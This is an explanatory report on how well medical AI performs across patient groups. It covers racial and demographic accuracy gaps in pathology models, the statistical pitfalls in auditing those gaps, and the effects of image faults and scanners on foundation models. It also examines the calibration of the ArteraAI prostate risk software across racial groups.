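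The researchers trained the breast and lung models on TCGA and tested them on slides from Mass General Brigham patients. They trained the glioma models on the EBRAINS brain tumour atlas and tested them on TCGA. Altogether, the test slides came from over 4,300 patients.

In all three tasks, AUROC was lower in Black patients than in white patients. The gaps were 3.0 points for breast cancer, 10.9 for lung cancer and 16.0 for *IDH1*, according to the abstract reproduced in Mahmood Lab's *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*. The lung gap means that if the model compared pairs of patients, one with each subtype, it would give the wrong patient the higher adenocarcinoma score in about 11 more of every 100 pairs when both patients were Black than when both were white.

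Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes the same gaps as differences in "producing correct classifications", which AUROC does not measure, and gives the breast cancer gap as 3.7.

These gaps appeared in commonly used types of model. Vaidya and colleagues also compared three networks that turn tiles into features: one trained on everyday photographs, one trained on slides, and UNI, a larger foundation model. They combined each with three methods of multiple-instance learning. Features from foundation models narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Using these features helped more than applying standard corrections, such as giving under-represented patients more weight in training, to weaker models.

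EBRAINS does not record race, so the researchers could not try those corrections on the glioma models or count the Black patients in their training data. Under-representation is a plausible explanation for the largest of the three gaps, but it cannot be confirmed from the records.

The hospital group's announcement also reports differences by insurance type and age group, but gives no figures. A gap by insurance is hard to interpret because insurance is closely tied to age in the United States, where most people join the public Medicare programme at 65. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 117 chest X-ray models. Within hospitals, 59 of the models had a significant gap in AUROC between insurance groups. None did when only patients of similar age were compared, although this also made the groups smaller and gaps harder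 to detect.

### Twenty types of cancer

Kun-Hsing Yu's team at Harvard Medical School published a wider audit in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025. According to Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, the team ran four pathology models on slides of 20 types of cancer from many institutions and compared the models' accuracy by self-reported race, gender and age.

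All four models were less accurate for some groups. They were worse at distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men, and breast cancer subtypes in younger patients. They were also worse at detecting breast, kidney, thyroid and stomach cancer in certain groups. Chen and colleagues cite significant disparities in 29.3% of diagnostic tasks overall.

How impressive that percentage is depends on what counts as a task, which Caruso does not define. Suppose that no real gaps exist and that researchers test each comparison at the usual 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests:

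| A task is affected if there is a significant gap in | Comparisons per task | Tasks affected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One model, for one characteristic | 1 | 5% |
| One model, for race, gender or age | 3 | 14% |
| Any of four models, for race, gender or age | 12 | Up to 46% |

The last figure assumes that the comparisons are independent. The four models read the same slides and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, 29.3% would be strong evidence of real gaps under the first definition and fairly weak evidence under the third. If the team corrected for multiple comparisons, chance could explain only a small part of the result under any of the definitions.

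Later work by one of the study's co-authors suggests that some gaps are real. *A Framework for Trustworthy Multi-Task Prediction and Fairness Inference* (Tsai, 2026) used a standard test for differences in AUROC, with a correction that limits the share of false findings. Some gaps remained statistically significant, both in the data used for training and in outside data.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

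Researchers often summarise unfairness as the difference in a model's performance between the best and worst groups. That difference can never be negative, so random variation alone will produce a gap even if the model works equally well for everyone. This gap tends to be larger when the groups are smaller.

Lotfinia and colleagues calculated how large a gap to expect by chance in several published audits, including the one by Vaidya and colleagues. For that audit they used sensitivity in three racial groups and corrected for multiple comparisons:

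| What the model had to recognise | Cases in smallest group | Gap in sensitivity | Average gap expected by chance | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal breast cancer | 69 | 5.7 points | 5.3 points | No |
| Lobular breast cancer | 55 | 17.5 points | 5.8 points | Yes |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 100 | 7.9 points | 2.4 points | Yes |
| Squamous cell lung cancer | 26 | 7.3 points | 8.7 points | No |
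| Glioma without *IDH1* mutation | 9 | 11.0 points | 12.5 points | No |
| Glioma with *IDH1* mutation | 15 | 29.5 points | 12.8 points | Yes |

Three of the six gaps are therefore larger than chance readily explains. The other three could be real, but the groups are too small to tell. One row has a group of only nine patients, so one extra mistake lowers sensitivity by 11 points, as much as the whole gap in that row.

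The re-analysis did not cover the AUROC gaps that Vaidya and colleagues reported. The 16-point *IDH1* gap needs particular caution. The smallest counts for any racial group in the table are 15 gliomas with the mutation and 9 without it. If both counts came from the same group, an AUROC of 0.85 for that group would have a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction. They may come from different groups, so the margin for Black patients could be narrower.

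Small gaps are even harder to study. An audit would need about 435 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 95% to 90%. None of the smallest groups in the table had more than 100.

Some researchers merge small groups, which can hide how a model performs for the patients most at risk. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* describes a fairness check on TCGA patients that grouped all 98 patients with a recorded race other than White as "Others". If a model did badly in Black patients and well in Asian patients, the average for "Others" might look normal.

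Treating several images from one patient as if they came from different patients causes the opposite problem, making chance differences look significant. Lotfinia and colleagues showed this by shuffling the race labels among chest X-ray patients, so that any gap between groups was due to chance. When they counted images instead of patients, 52% of the tests for a gap in false positive rates were significant, rather than the expected 5%. Pathology audits face the same risk because one patient often has many slides.

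### Poor ranking or the wrong threshold?

A model can make more mistakes in one group for two different reasons. It may be worse at ranking that group's patients with disease above those without, which lowers the group's AUROC. Or it may rank them equally well but give the whole group lower scores, so it misses more disease and raises fewer false alarms.

The second pattern was common in the chest X-ray models. At one hospital, none of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC, but 107 had one in the false positive rate. Among patients under 40 there, the models typically detected 70% of findings in White patients and 50% in Hispanic or Latino patients. They typically raised false alarms on 28 of every 100 clear X-rays from White patients and 13 of every 100 from Hispanic or Latino patients. An audit that reported only AUROC could have missed these differences. *OphMAE* (2026),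 on AI for eye scans, also found that groups with similar AUROCs often differed in sensitivity and predictive value.

The chest X-ray result does not prove that the models ranked patients equally well. The typical gap in AUROC at that hospital was 6 points, but a gap had to be about 8 points to be statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests.

Vaidya and colleagues' breast cancer results might reflect a threshold problem. The AUROC gap between white and Black patients was only 3.0 points, but sensitivity for lobular cancer differed by 17.5 points between the racial groups where it was highest and lowest. This is only weak evidence, because the two figures compare different sets of groups and may come from different versions of the model.

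If the lung gap of 10.9 points is accurate, however, developers would need to improve the model to remove it, because adjusting the threshold will not. A lower threshold for Black patients would catch more adenocarcinomas but also mislabel more squamous cell cancers, because the model would still rank their cases less accurately.

### Why equal numbers may not be enough

Yu's team proposed three explanations for the gaps. The simplest is that some groups contribute few slides, so a model has less chance to learn how tumours vary within those groups. But the models sometimes did worse in one group even when the groups were similar in size, so the team looked for other causes.

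Cancers are more common in some groups than in others, which can lead a model to make more mistakes for some groups. Suppose a training set has 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 300 in the first and 100 in the second have stomach cancer. The model has only a third as many cancers to learn from in the second group. It could also reduce its training errors by using traces of group membership in the images to give the second group lower scores. With one threshold for everyone, it would then miss more of that group's cancers.

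The team's third explanation is that tumours differ between groups at the molecular level. A model may learn to recognise a particular cancer by the visible effects of a common mutation. It will then do worse in groups where fewer tumours have that mutation.

An invented example shows how this could happen without the model treating any two similar tumours differently. Suppose it recognises 98% of lung adenocarcinomas that have a certain mutation and 85% of those that do not. Half of the adenocarcinomas in Group A have the mutation, compared with 15% in Group B:

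- Sensitivity in Group A is 0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 85% = 91.5%.
- Sensitivity in Group B is 0.15 × 98% + 0.85 × 85% = 87.0%.

The gap is 4.5 points no matter how many patients from each group are in the test set. Adding Group B patients to the training set would help only if it taught the model to recognise tumours without the mutation. Adding slides of these tumours from Group A might help just as much.

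Lotfinia and colleagues trained some feature-extracting networks on a balanced set of chest X-rays, with 5,576 images from each of five racial categories. Within hospitals, the typical racial gap in false positive rates was 9.6 percentage points with these networks, 9.2 with publicly available ones and 9.3 with an untrained network whose weights were random. The gap evidently did not depend on what the feature extractor had learned. However, the final classifiers all learned from unbalanced data, so the experiment does not show what balancing every stage would achieve.

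Yu believes that the pathology models infer demographic information from slides and rely on it for diagnosis. Chen and colleagues point out that unequal accuracy alone is not enough to establish this.

Differences between hospitals are a plausible alternative explanation for the gaps in the Harvard audit, which pooled slides from many hospitals. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from different hospitals, 40 of the 117 chest X-ray models had a significant racial gap in AUROC. None had a significant gap within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The racial mix differed between the hospitals, so some of the apparent racial gap was probably due to differences between hospitals.

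Lung cancer subtyping can also depend on the hospital. In Lin and colleagues' reversed-hospital test, accuracy with UNI's features fell from 94% to 80%. This does not show that hospitals caused the racial gap in lung cancer. Hospital differences are less able to explain Vaidya and colleagues' lung result, because all the test patients came from one hospital group.

Even within a hospital, one group may have harder cases. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* mentions referral patterns as one source of such differences. If patients from one group mostly come to a specialist centre after another hospital has struggled with the diagnosis, any model is likely to do worse on their slides. Researchers can partly allow for differences between groups by resampling the test set. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) describes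 doing this for group size and disease frequency. Resampling cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how difficult each tumour was to classify.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* tested whether race-related information affects the output of a model that reads pathology reports, rather than slides, to identify where in the body a cancer is. The researchers found little overlap between the features the model used and those that predicted race. Removing the overlapping features changed accuracy scores for White, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 points, though results for smaller groups varied more. This is reassuring for this text model, but it may not apply to slide models, which could use stain, texture and scanner traces that reports do not contain.

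### Would these errors reach patients?

In both audits, researchers ran models on existing slides. The results did not affect anyone's treatment, and neither audit measured harm to patients. Yet OECD's *AI Pathology Models Exhibit Demographic Bias in Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, classifies the bias as an "AI incident" that caused direct harm and physical injury. Yu's team still lists the effect of AI bias on patients' outcomes as a question for future research.

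The audits are also weak evidence about authorised products. The US products that search biopsies for cancer work only on prostate tissue, whereas Vaidya and colleagues studied breast cancer, lung cancer and glioma. Companies may also have trained their products on slides that are more or less varied than TCGA's, and buyers often cannot find out which. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the demographic make-up of the training data was disclosed for fewer than 30% of authorised AI devices across all fields of medicine. The FDA summaries for Paige Prostate and Galen do not include accuracy by race.

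A pathologist who checks the model's output could catch some errors, depending largely on the task. If a model confuses two lung cancer subtypes, the pathologist can look at the same cells and order special stains. But if it wrongly predicts that a glioma has no *IDH1* mutation, looking at the slide again will not reliably reveal the mistake, and only a laboratory test can confirm the mutation. A gap between groups in the accuracy of mutation prediction is therefore more dangerous if a hospital uses the model to decide who gets tested.

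In the Paige study, pathologists rarely changed a positive answer on a cancer slide to "no cancer" after seeing the software's output. But they had already answered by then, and they might be easier to mislead in a laboratory where the software analyzes slides first.

Human review also does less to close a gap between groups if the reviewers' own accuracy differs in a similar way. In one of the studies that Lotfinia and colleagues re-analysed, dermatologists' sensitivity for skin cancer differed by 44 percentage points between patients with different skin tones. The gaps for three AI models on the same images were 4, 29 and 46 points. Pathologists may be less affected because they usually cannot tell a patient's race from a stained slide, but they could still find tumours that are common in one group harder to classify. To test whether review closes the gap, researchers would need pathologists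 to read the same slides with and without a model, and enough patients from each group to compare the final diagnoses.

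## What happens when images are poorer or come from another hospital?

A model can make more mistakes for one patient than for another because of the laboratory that prepared the slide or the equipment in the endoscopy room. Researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose with many kinds of image fault. They have also found that pathology foundation models are sensitive to the hospital and scanner as well as to the tissue. Fine-tuning reduces that sensitivity considerably. Most of these studies did not collect the data needed to tell whether poorer patients get lower-quality images.

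### How a slide image goes wrong

| Fault | How it arises | What changes in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed fixation | Cells start to break down before formalin reaches them | Nuclei lose fine texture and cell borders become indistinct |
| Thick section | The blade cuts too deep, so light passes through more dye | Pixels darken and nuclei overlap |
| Stain variation | Laboratories use different reagents and timings | The purples and pinks shift in hue and strength |
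| Fold | The section doubles over on the glass | A dark band appears, often out of focus |
| Pen mark | A pathologist inks the glass | A strong colour covers the tissue |
| Blur | The scanner focuses at the wrong depth | Edges and nuclear texture fade |
| Scanner colour | Lamps, sensors and software differ | The same tissue gets different colour values |
| Compression | Software discards detail to shrink the file | Fine texture disappears and blocky edges appear |

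A modest difference in section thickness visibly changes the image, because the light that gets through falls exponentially with the amount of dye. If a spot on a 4-micron section lets through 50% of the light, the same spot at 6 microns lets through 0.5^1.5, or about 35%. On a linear brightness scale from 0 to 255, the pixel for that spot drops from about 128 to 90.

In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) added artificial faults to image tiles of prostate tissue. They used only tiles that an existing cancer detector had classified correctly, so every later error came from the change to the image. With a slight blur that pathologists would still tolerate, the detector missed 2,476 of 50,000 tumour tiles, or 5%. A synthetic thread on the tissue, with some blur around it, reduced the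 F1 score to as low as 0.92. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1.0 is perfect.) Compression did less damage, with F1 staying above 0.95 until the JPEG quality setting fell below 15%. Many scanners use 80%.

Some of the smaller losses may have little to do with image quality. Rotating the tiles lowered F1 to about 0.98, and a greasy fingerprint had roughly the same effect. The researchers started with only tiles the model had classified correctly, so any change could lower the score but not raise it.

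The test covered one older model and scored tiles individually. A large tumour fills many tiles, so the model could miss 5% of them and still flag the slide, but a tumour half a millimetre across fills only a few. The researchers did not simulate delayed fixation or thick sections.

The team scanned slides from the same 51 patients on three machines. Extra brightness and contrast did unusual damage to the images from one machine, whose operator turned out to have adjusted it by eye instead of using the manufacturer's settings.

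Slide-level models usually give no warning of image faults such as blur. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that a blurred tile enters multiple-instance learning like any other tile, and the model produces a score as usual.

### Faults in endoscopy video

Endoscopy video has its own faults, some of which the endoscopist can correct during the examination:

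- Poor bowel preparation leaves fluid and stool on the bowel wall. They hide polyps from the doctor and the software alike, and a lump of stool can look like a polyp. The endoscopist can wash the wall, but this takes time.
- Older scopes may record fewer pixels. Standard-definition video has about a fifth as many as full high definition, so a small polyp that covers 500 pixels in high definition covers about 100 in the same view on the older scope.
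- Older processors may produce different colours, sharpness and noise, much as different slide scanners do.
- Bubbles cover the wall and create bright, round reflections that the software may mistake for the edge of a polyp.
- Fast withdrawal smears the image and shortens the time each polyp is in view. At 30 frames a second, a polyp visible for two seconds appears in 60 frames, and one visible for half a second appears in 15.

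The last point matters for software that pools neighbouring frames to reduce false alarms. Fifteen frames would fill the 13-frame window described earlier but not the 29-frame one, so a setting that works well in a careful examination could miss polyps in a hurried one.

These effects follow from optics and timing. They are not enough to predict how many polyps a given product would miss, because that also depends on the video its developers used to train it.

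### One set of slides, five scanners

When slides come from different hospitals, the patients, the staining and the scanner all differ. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides, all from one Stockholm hospital, on five machines. They used features from 14 networks to train models on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and three biomarkers, then ran these models on every scan.

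AUROC was mostly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. With a fixed threshold, a model could therefore classify the same slide as positive on one scanner and negative on another. Agreement between a model's classifications across the five scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

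Larger and newer networks were not consistently more stable. CONCH and its successor, which learned from images paired with captions, were among the most stable but not among the most accurate. Most networks did somewhat worse at grading tumours on images from the Grundium Ocus20, a scanner limited to 20× magnification.

### Measuring how much the hospital matters

Researchers compare models by looking at which tiles each one places close together. If a model responds mainly to disease, a tile's nearest neighbours should show the same disease, whichever hospital they came from. The neighbours should come from the same hospital as the tile if the model responds mainly to staining and scanning.

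de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this into a robustness index. For every tile, they took the 50 nearest neighbours. They counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its hospital, then divided the first total by the second. An index above 1 means that cancer type matters more.

An invented tile shows how the arithmetic works:

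| Its 50 nearest neighbours | Same cancer type | Different cancer type |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 24 | 16 |
| Different hospital | 6 | 4 |

Here 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, so the index is 30/40 = 0.75.

De Jong and his co-authors tested ten models on 2,000 TCGA tiles from five hospitals and tissue suppliers. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1; UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74. For all but one model, a simple classifier could identify a tile's source from the model's features with 93% to 99% accuracy. With UNI's features, it identified the source correctly 96% of the time but the cancer type only 71% of the time.

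The source also affected the mistakes. When Phikon-v2's features led to the wrong cancer type, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same source as the tile, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The 24 neighbours that match on both tissue class and hospital count in both the numerator and the denominator of this index, which pulls it towards 1. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, use a stricter version in their benchmark, PathoROB. It counts only neighbours with the same tissue class from a different hospital (SO) and those with a different class from the same hospital (OS).

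Robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

For the invented tile, this gives 6/(6 + 16) = 0.27. The scale runs from 0 to 1, with balance at 0.5, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

PathoROB covers 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877. As an example of the possible consequences, BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of PathoROB's developers work, describes a model that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile from there as normal.

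The stricter index has problems too. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined it on Camelyon, a set of lymph node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Most tiles had neither useful kind of neighbour, so only 10% to 46% counted towards a model's score, and different tiles counted for different models.

Grisi and colleagues instead searched outwards from every tile until they found both different tissue from the same hospital and matching tissue from another, then compared the distances. With Virchow2, 13% of tiles were at least as close to the different tissue as to the matching tissue. The figure was 65% with UNI and 99% with Hibou-L. All 20 pathology models had some tiles like this, including those with good averages.

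A model with a higher index can still be worse at pathology. On Camelyon, a network trained only on everyday photographs had an index of 0.56 and UNI had 0.11, but UNI's features separated tumour from normal tissue with 98% accuracy, compared with 92% for the other network's.

### Differences within one hospital

Models can have trouble with a new slide even when it comes from a familiar hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte's benchmark consists of nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient at Radboud, a Dutch hospital. They used features from seven foundation models to classify tiles as benign or as one of the Gleason patterns, which pathologists use to grade prostate cancer.

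Depending on the model, accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training and test tiles came from the same slide. When the researchers trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth, accuracy fell by 20 to 27 points, to between 47% and 60%. By my calculation from the benchmark's tile counts, labelling every tile as pattern 4 would average about 46% accuracy, so some models did only slightly better than that.

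Nine slides are too few to rank the models, and training on eight slides is very different from training a commercial product. Staining and scanning explain only part of the drop, because patients' tumours also differ. HistoEncoder, the one model trained specifically on prostate tissue, was the most accurate on new slides. It could also be used to identify which slide a tile came from with 90% accuracy, the highest of any model. Reducing slide-specific information is therefore not the only way to make a model work better on new slides.

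### Correcting the colours or the model

Stain normalisation is the older remedy. The widely used Macenko method first converts each pixel's brightness into how much light the dyes absorbed. It then estimates the colours of haematoxylin and eosin on the slide and calculates how much of each dye every pixel contains. Finally, it redraws the image using the dye colours of a reference slide.

Stain normalisation can correct a slide that is too pink, but it cannot restore detail lost to blur. Ink and blood also violate the method's assumption that all the colour comes from two dyes. The prostate detector in the 2021 stress test already used Macenko normalisation and still lost accuracy when images had other faults. Howard and colleagues found that, even after normalisation, models could still identify which hospital a TCGA slide came from.

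Another option is to train the final diagnostic model on more varied images. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that, in tests on soft-tissue tumours, foundation models handled new stains and scanners better when training included a few slides with varied staining. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used lung cancer specimens scanned on several machines to train an extra layer between the foundation model and a predictor of *EGFR* mutations. Predictions varied less between scanners, and AUROC rose.

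Both approaches leave the foundation model unchanged, so developers have to repeat the work for each new task. In July 2026, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, reported adjusting ten foundation models directly. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Six of the ten show the range:

| Model | Index before | Index after |
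|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The researchers had not used any of the five Camelyon hospitals for fine-tuning, so the gains there suggest that the models had learned to ignore differences in stains and scanners more generally. The models' average score on 63 slide-level tasks also rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6. Phikon remained a poor choice for a new hospital. Its Camelyon score rose from 0.01 to only 0.24, so the hospital still influenced the model more than the disease did.

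*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reports that other developers could not repeat this work from its paper, which still had no methods section in September 2026. It presents an open alternative called SPECTRA, which uses a public collection of tissue sections prepared with 13 versions of the H&E stain and scanned on seven machines. The images are aligned so that the same spot can be found in each one.

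During training, the model gets a tile from one combination of stain and scanner, plus 900 tiles from another combination, and has to pick the one that shows the same spot in the tissue. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model can only tell them apart by their tissue. This teaches it to give matching spots similar features. The number of parameters trained is less than 5% of the number in the original model.

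SPECTRA raised the index for all seven models tested, to between 0.84 and 0.91. Its developers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep, so the index may overstate the improvement. But a separate test supports the result. On combinations that included a stain or scanner left out of training, the models matched spots correctly across scanners more than 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 98% before. Problems remain, including calibration, which got worse for several models.

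### When software rejects the slide

Laboratories can also use quality-control software to find faulty images before a diagnostic model analyses them. The software may discard a few tiles, flag a slide for rescanning or stop the model from giving a result. This prevents some wrong answers, but it can hide a difference between hospitals.

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 slides, 100 of them with cancer (the numbers here are invented). The software rejects 2% of slides at the first hospital and 12% at the second, whatever the diagnosis. It then finds 95% of the cancers on the slides it accepts at both hospitals. An audit of accepted slides would show identical sensitivity, yet the software flags about 93 of the 100 cancers at the first hospital and 84 at the second. The second hospital also has 120 rejected slides to rescan or recut, compared with 20 at the first. Patients whose slides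 are rejected wait longer, or a pathologist reads their slides without the software.

The available figures come from studies, not routine work. Ibex excluded 3% of slides from its Galen reader study for poor quality. In a study of 339 Iraqi biopsy slides, discussed below, the models produced a result for every slide, but staff had rescanned slides by hand when automatic focusing failed. Neither figure shows how rejection rates differ between hospitals.

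Thiringer and colleagues provide evidence that rejection can depend on equipment. They had planned to filter out blurred tiles, but did not apply the filter to the Stockholm slides because, for some slides, the amount it excluded varied substantially when the same glass slide was scanned on different scanners. A hospital could therefore have more tissue rejected because of its scanner, even if its technicians prepared the slides just as well.

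Quality-control software also makes mistakes of its own:

- One detector wrongly flagged about 10% of the tissue on clean slides. Choosing its training tiles more carefully cut this to under 2%, according to *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026).
- The detector presented by Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026), in *The APL Doesn't Fall Far From The Tree*, found blur, dark spots and pen marks better than two earlier tools, but struggled with folds and blood.
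- A model that checks how a laboratory fixed the tissue had an AUROC of 0.88 on slides from Leica scanners and 0.72 on slides from two other makers' scanners, as *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) reports.

### Do poorer patients get poorer images?

It is reasonable to suspect that hospitals with less money produce poorer images. A laboratory may have an older scanner and too few technicians to fix tissue promptly, and an endoscopy unit may keep its scopes for longer. But this is an inference. The stress test used artificial faults, PathoROB groups tiles by tissue and hospital, and the Stockholm slides all came from one place, so none of these designs can link image quality to a patient's income or race. To do that, researchers would need to grade consecutive images from hospitals that serve different populations, and record who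 the patients were and where the model went wrong.

An image can also differ from the training images and still be of good quality. A wealthy hospital with an unusual stain could get worse results than a struggling one that uses the same scanner as the developers.

The most direct test from a poorly resourced setting is somewhat reassuring. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ran three models on the PAR dataset of Iraqi prostate biopsies described earlier. They had trained the models to grade prostate cancer using only Swedish and Norwegian slides. The models agreed with pathologists about as closely as the pathologists agreed with each other (0.801 and 0.799, where 1 is perfect agreement).

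The models detected 97% to 99% of the cancers identified by the main pathologist, but differed more from each other on benign slides. Specificity was 94.5% for a model built for prostate cancer, 88% with Virchow2's features and 85% with UNI's. Serious disagreements with both Iraqi pathologists, such as calling a higher-grade cancer benign, occurred on 5 of 337 slides with the prostate model and 16 with UNI.

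However, the study did not test the images that an Iraqi hospital would produce by itself. The stain on some older slides had faded, so the team cut fresh sections from the stored tissue blocks and shipped them to Sweden for scanning. The tissue had originally been fixed locally, which did not stop the models from working, but the scanning, focusing and rescanning took place in a well-equipped research institute.

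One of the three scanners, the Grundium Ocus40, was compact and cheaper, so a laboratory with few slides might be able to afford it. Each model's grades from Ocus40 scans agreed closely (above 0.90) with its grades from the two larger machines' scans. This may not hold for every cheap scanner, because in Stockholm most networks did worse at grading on scans from Grundium's 20× version.

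## Does a risk score mean the same thing for every patient?

Software that looks for cancer is right or wrong about each slide, and further tests can usually settle which. A prognostic tool is harder to check because it estimates a probability. If it gives a man a 3% risk of metastasis (spread to distant organs) within ten years and his cancer then spreads, the estimate may still have been correct, since three in every 100 patients with that score are expected to have metastasis. Researchers can check only the tool's calibration, which is how closely predicted risk matches actual risk across many patients. For the tool to be fair, the two have to match in every group of patients.

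A doctor and patient may decide to monitor a tumour instead of treating it because its risk score is "low". If "low" means a 3% risk for most patients but 9% for some, the second group faces three times the risk it agreed to. This can happen even if the model ranks patients well within both groups. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* describes a model from another field that was trained on Black and White patients together and consistently underestimated Black patients' risk.

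The FDA has authorised two prognostic tools that analyse tissue slides, ArteraAI Prostate and ArteraAI Breast. In the validation study for each, African American patients had a different risk of metastasis from other patients with the same risk label. The differences were in opposite directions in the two studies, and both are based on very few metastases.

### How ArteraAI Prostate sorts patients

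A pathologist first diagnoses the cancer, then uploads the slides with the highest tumour grade. The software calculates a score from the images alone and applies two cutoffs to sort the patient into low, intermediate or high risk. Its report gives a category for the ten-year risk of metastasis and another for death from prostate cancer. For low- and intermediate-risk patients, it also gives the risk of metastasis as a percentage. The software is for men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread and who could have surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance (regular checks, with treatment only if the cancer progresses).

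According to the FDA, Artera trained the model on slides from randomised trials and other clinical studies, along with the patients' later outcomes. The data included 1,133 metastases and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. Training on outcomes keeps the model from reproducing pathologists' mistakes. However, trial patients get planned treatment and regular follow-up, so the same tumour may carry a higher risk in someone whose care is worse.

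The validation study covered 886 patients at three US sites. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's tables, which give these ten-year risks of metastasis, with the number of metastases and patients in brackets:

| Category | All patients | African American patients | All other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.1% (30 of 144) | 35.6% (2 of 10) | 27.4% (28 of 134) |
| Intermediate | 6.6% (12 of 214) | 8.7% (2 of 26) | 6.3% (10 of 188) |
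| Low | 3.3% (13 of 528) | 9.0% (2 of 36) | 2.9% (11 of 492) |
| Overall | 8.1% (55 of 886) | 13.5% (6 of 72) | 7.7% (49 of 814) |

The percentages are higher than the simple fractions because many patients had less than ten years of follow-up. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the risk among patients still under observation each time a metastasis occurs, then combines these risks. A late metastasis raises the estimate more because fewer patients remain under observation.

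Across the whole study, patients in the high-risk category had more than eight times the risk of those in the low-risk category.

### A contrast that rests on two metastases

The 9.0% risk for African American patients in the low category is based on two metastases among 36 men. The estimate would be 9.0% if, for example, 30 men were still under observation at the first metastasis and 17 at the second. In that example, the estimate would be about 3% without the second metastasis or 6% without the first. The confidence interval runs from 1.3%, less than half the risk of other "low" patients, to 26.3%, nearly the risk of other "high" patients.

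Chance could easily explain the gap. If the true risk were the same as in other patients and follow-up were similar, a group of 36 would have two or more metastases about one time in five.

There are also reasons to suspect miscalibration. In all three categories, the risk was higher in African American patients than in other patients. If the risk in each category had been the same for both groups, the African American patients' mix of categories would imply an overall risk of about 7.5%, but the estimate from their outcomes was 13.5%. The excess is less striking in raw numbers, because six metastases occurred where a little over four would be expected. Chance would produce six or more about one time in four.

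If the gap is real, it could come from differences in treatment or clinical factors rather than from the software misreading the tissue. Imaging Technology News (2025) notes that Black men in the United States often receive less aggressive treatment for prostate cancer. The software also does not use clinical information such as tumour stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood. Two men with similar slides would get similar scores even if one had a much higher PSA. The FDA's tables do not break down stage, PSA or treatment by race, so they can't show whether these factors contributed.

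The risk within a score category seems to differ by treatment. In the intermediate category, the estimated risk of metastasis was 13.6% after radiotherapy and 2.1% under active surveillance, but these estimates are based on only five metastases and one metastasis, respectively. Doctors probably chose radiotherapy for patients who already appeared to be at higher risk.

Patients in the same risk category can also have different average risks in two groups, even when every score is well calibrated. "Low" covers a range of scores, and one group's patients may cluster near the top of that range. Comparing patients with the same score would test for this, but 36 patients are too few to divide further.

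The FDA concluded that the risk categories "are validated between African American and Non-African American patients", but it acknowledged the higher risks and advised taking the small number of African American patients into account when using the estimates. Its conclusion goes further than the data allow. Among African American patients, the estimated risk was slightly higher in the low category than in the intermediate one, and the high category's interval ran from 1.6% to 77.2%. These results are compatible with either equal calibration or a serious failure of calibration.

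The FDA's conditions for this new class of device require an analysis of relevant population groups but set no minimum group size. A study would need about 230 patients in the low-risk category from each group, all followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 9% risk from a 2.9% risk.

### Evidence from Artera's other prostate test

Artera also sells a laboratory test for prostate cancer, and most published research on race concerns the model behind that test. The test combines slides with clinical information, whereas the authorised software uses slides alone. According to a sample report from Artera, the laboratory test's estimates are calibrated to 1,236 patients who had radiotherapy between 1992 and 2009. The authorised software's validation included men who had surgery or active surveillance, all diagnosed since 2005. Evidence that the laboratory test is well calibrated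 would therefore not show that the authorised software is too.

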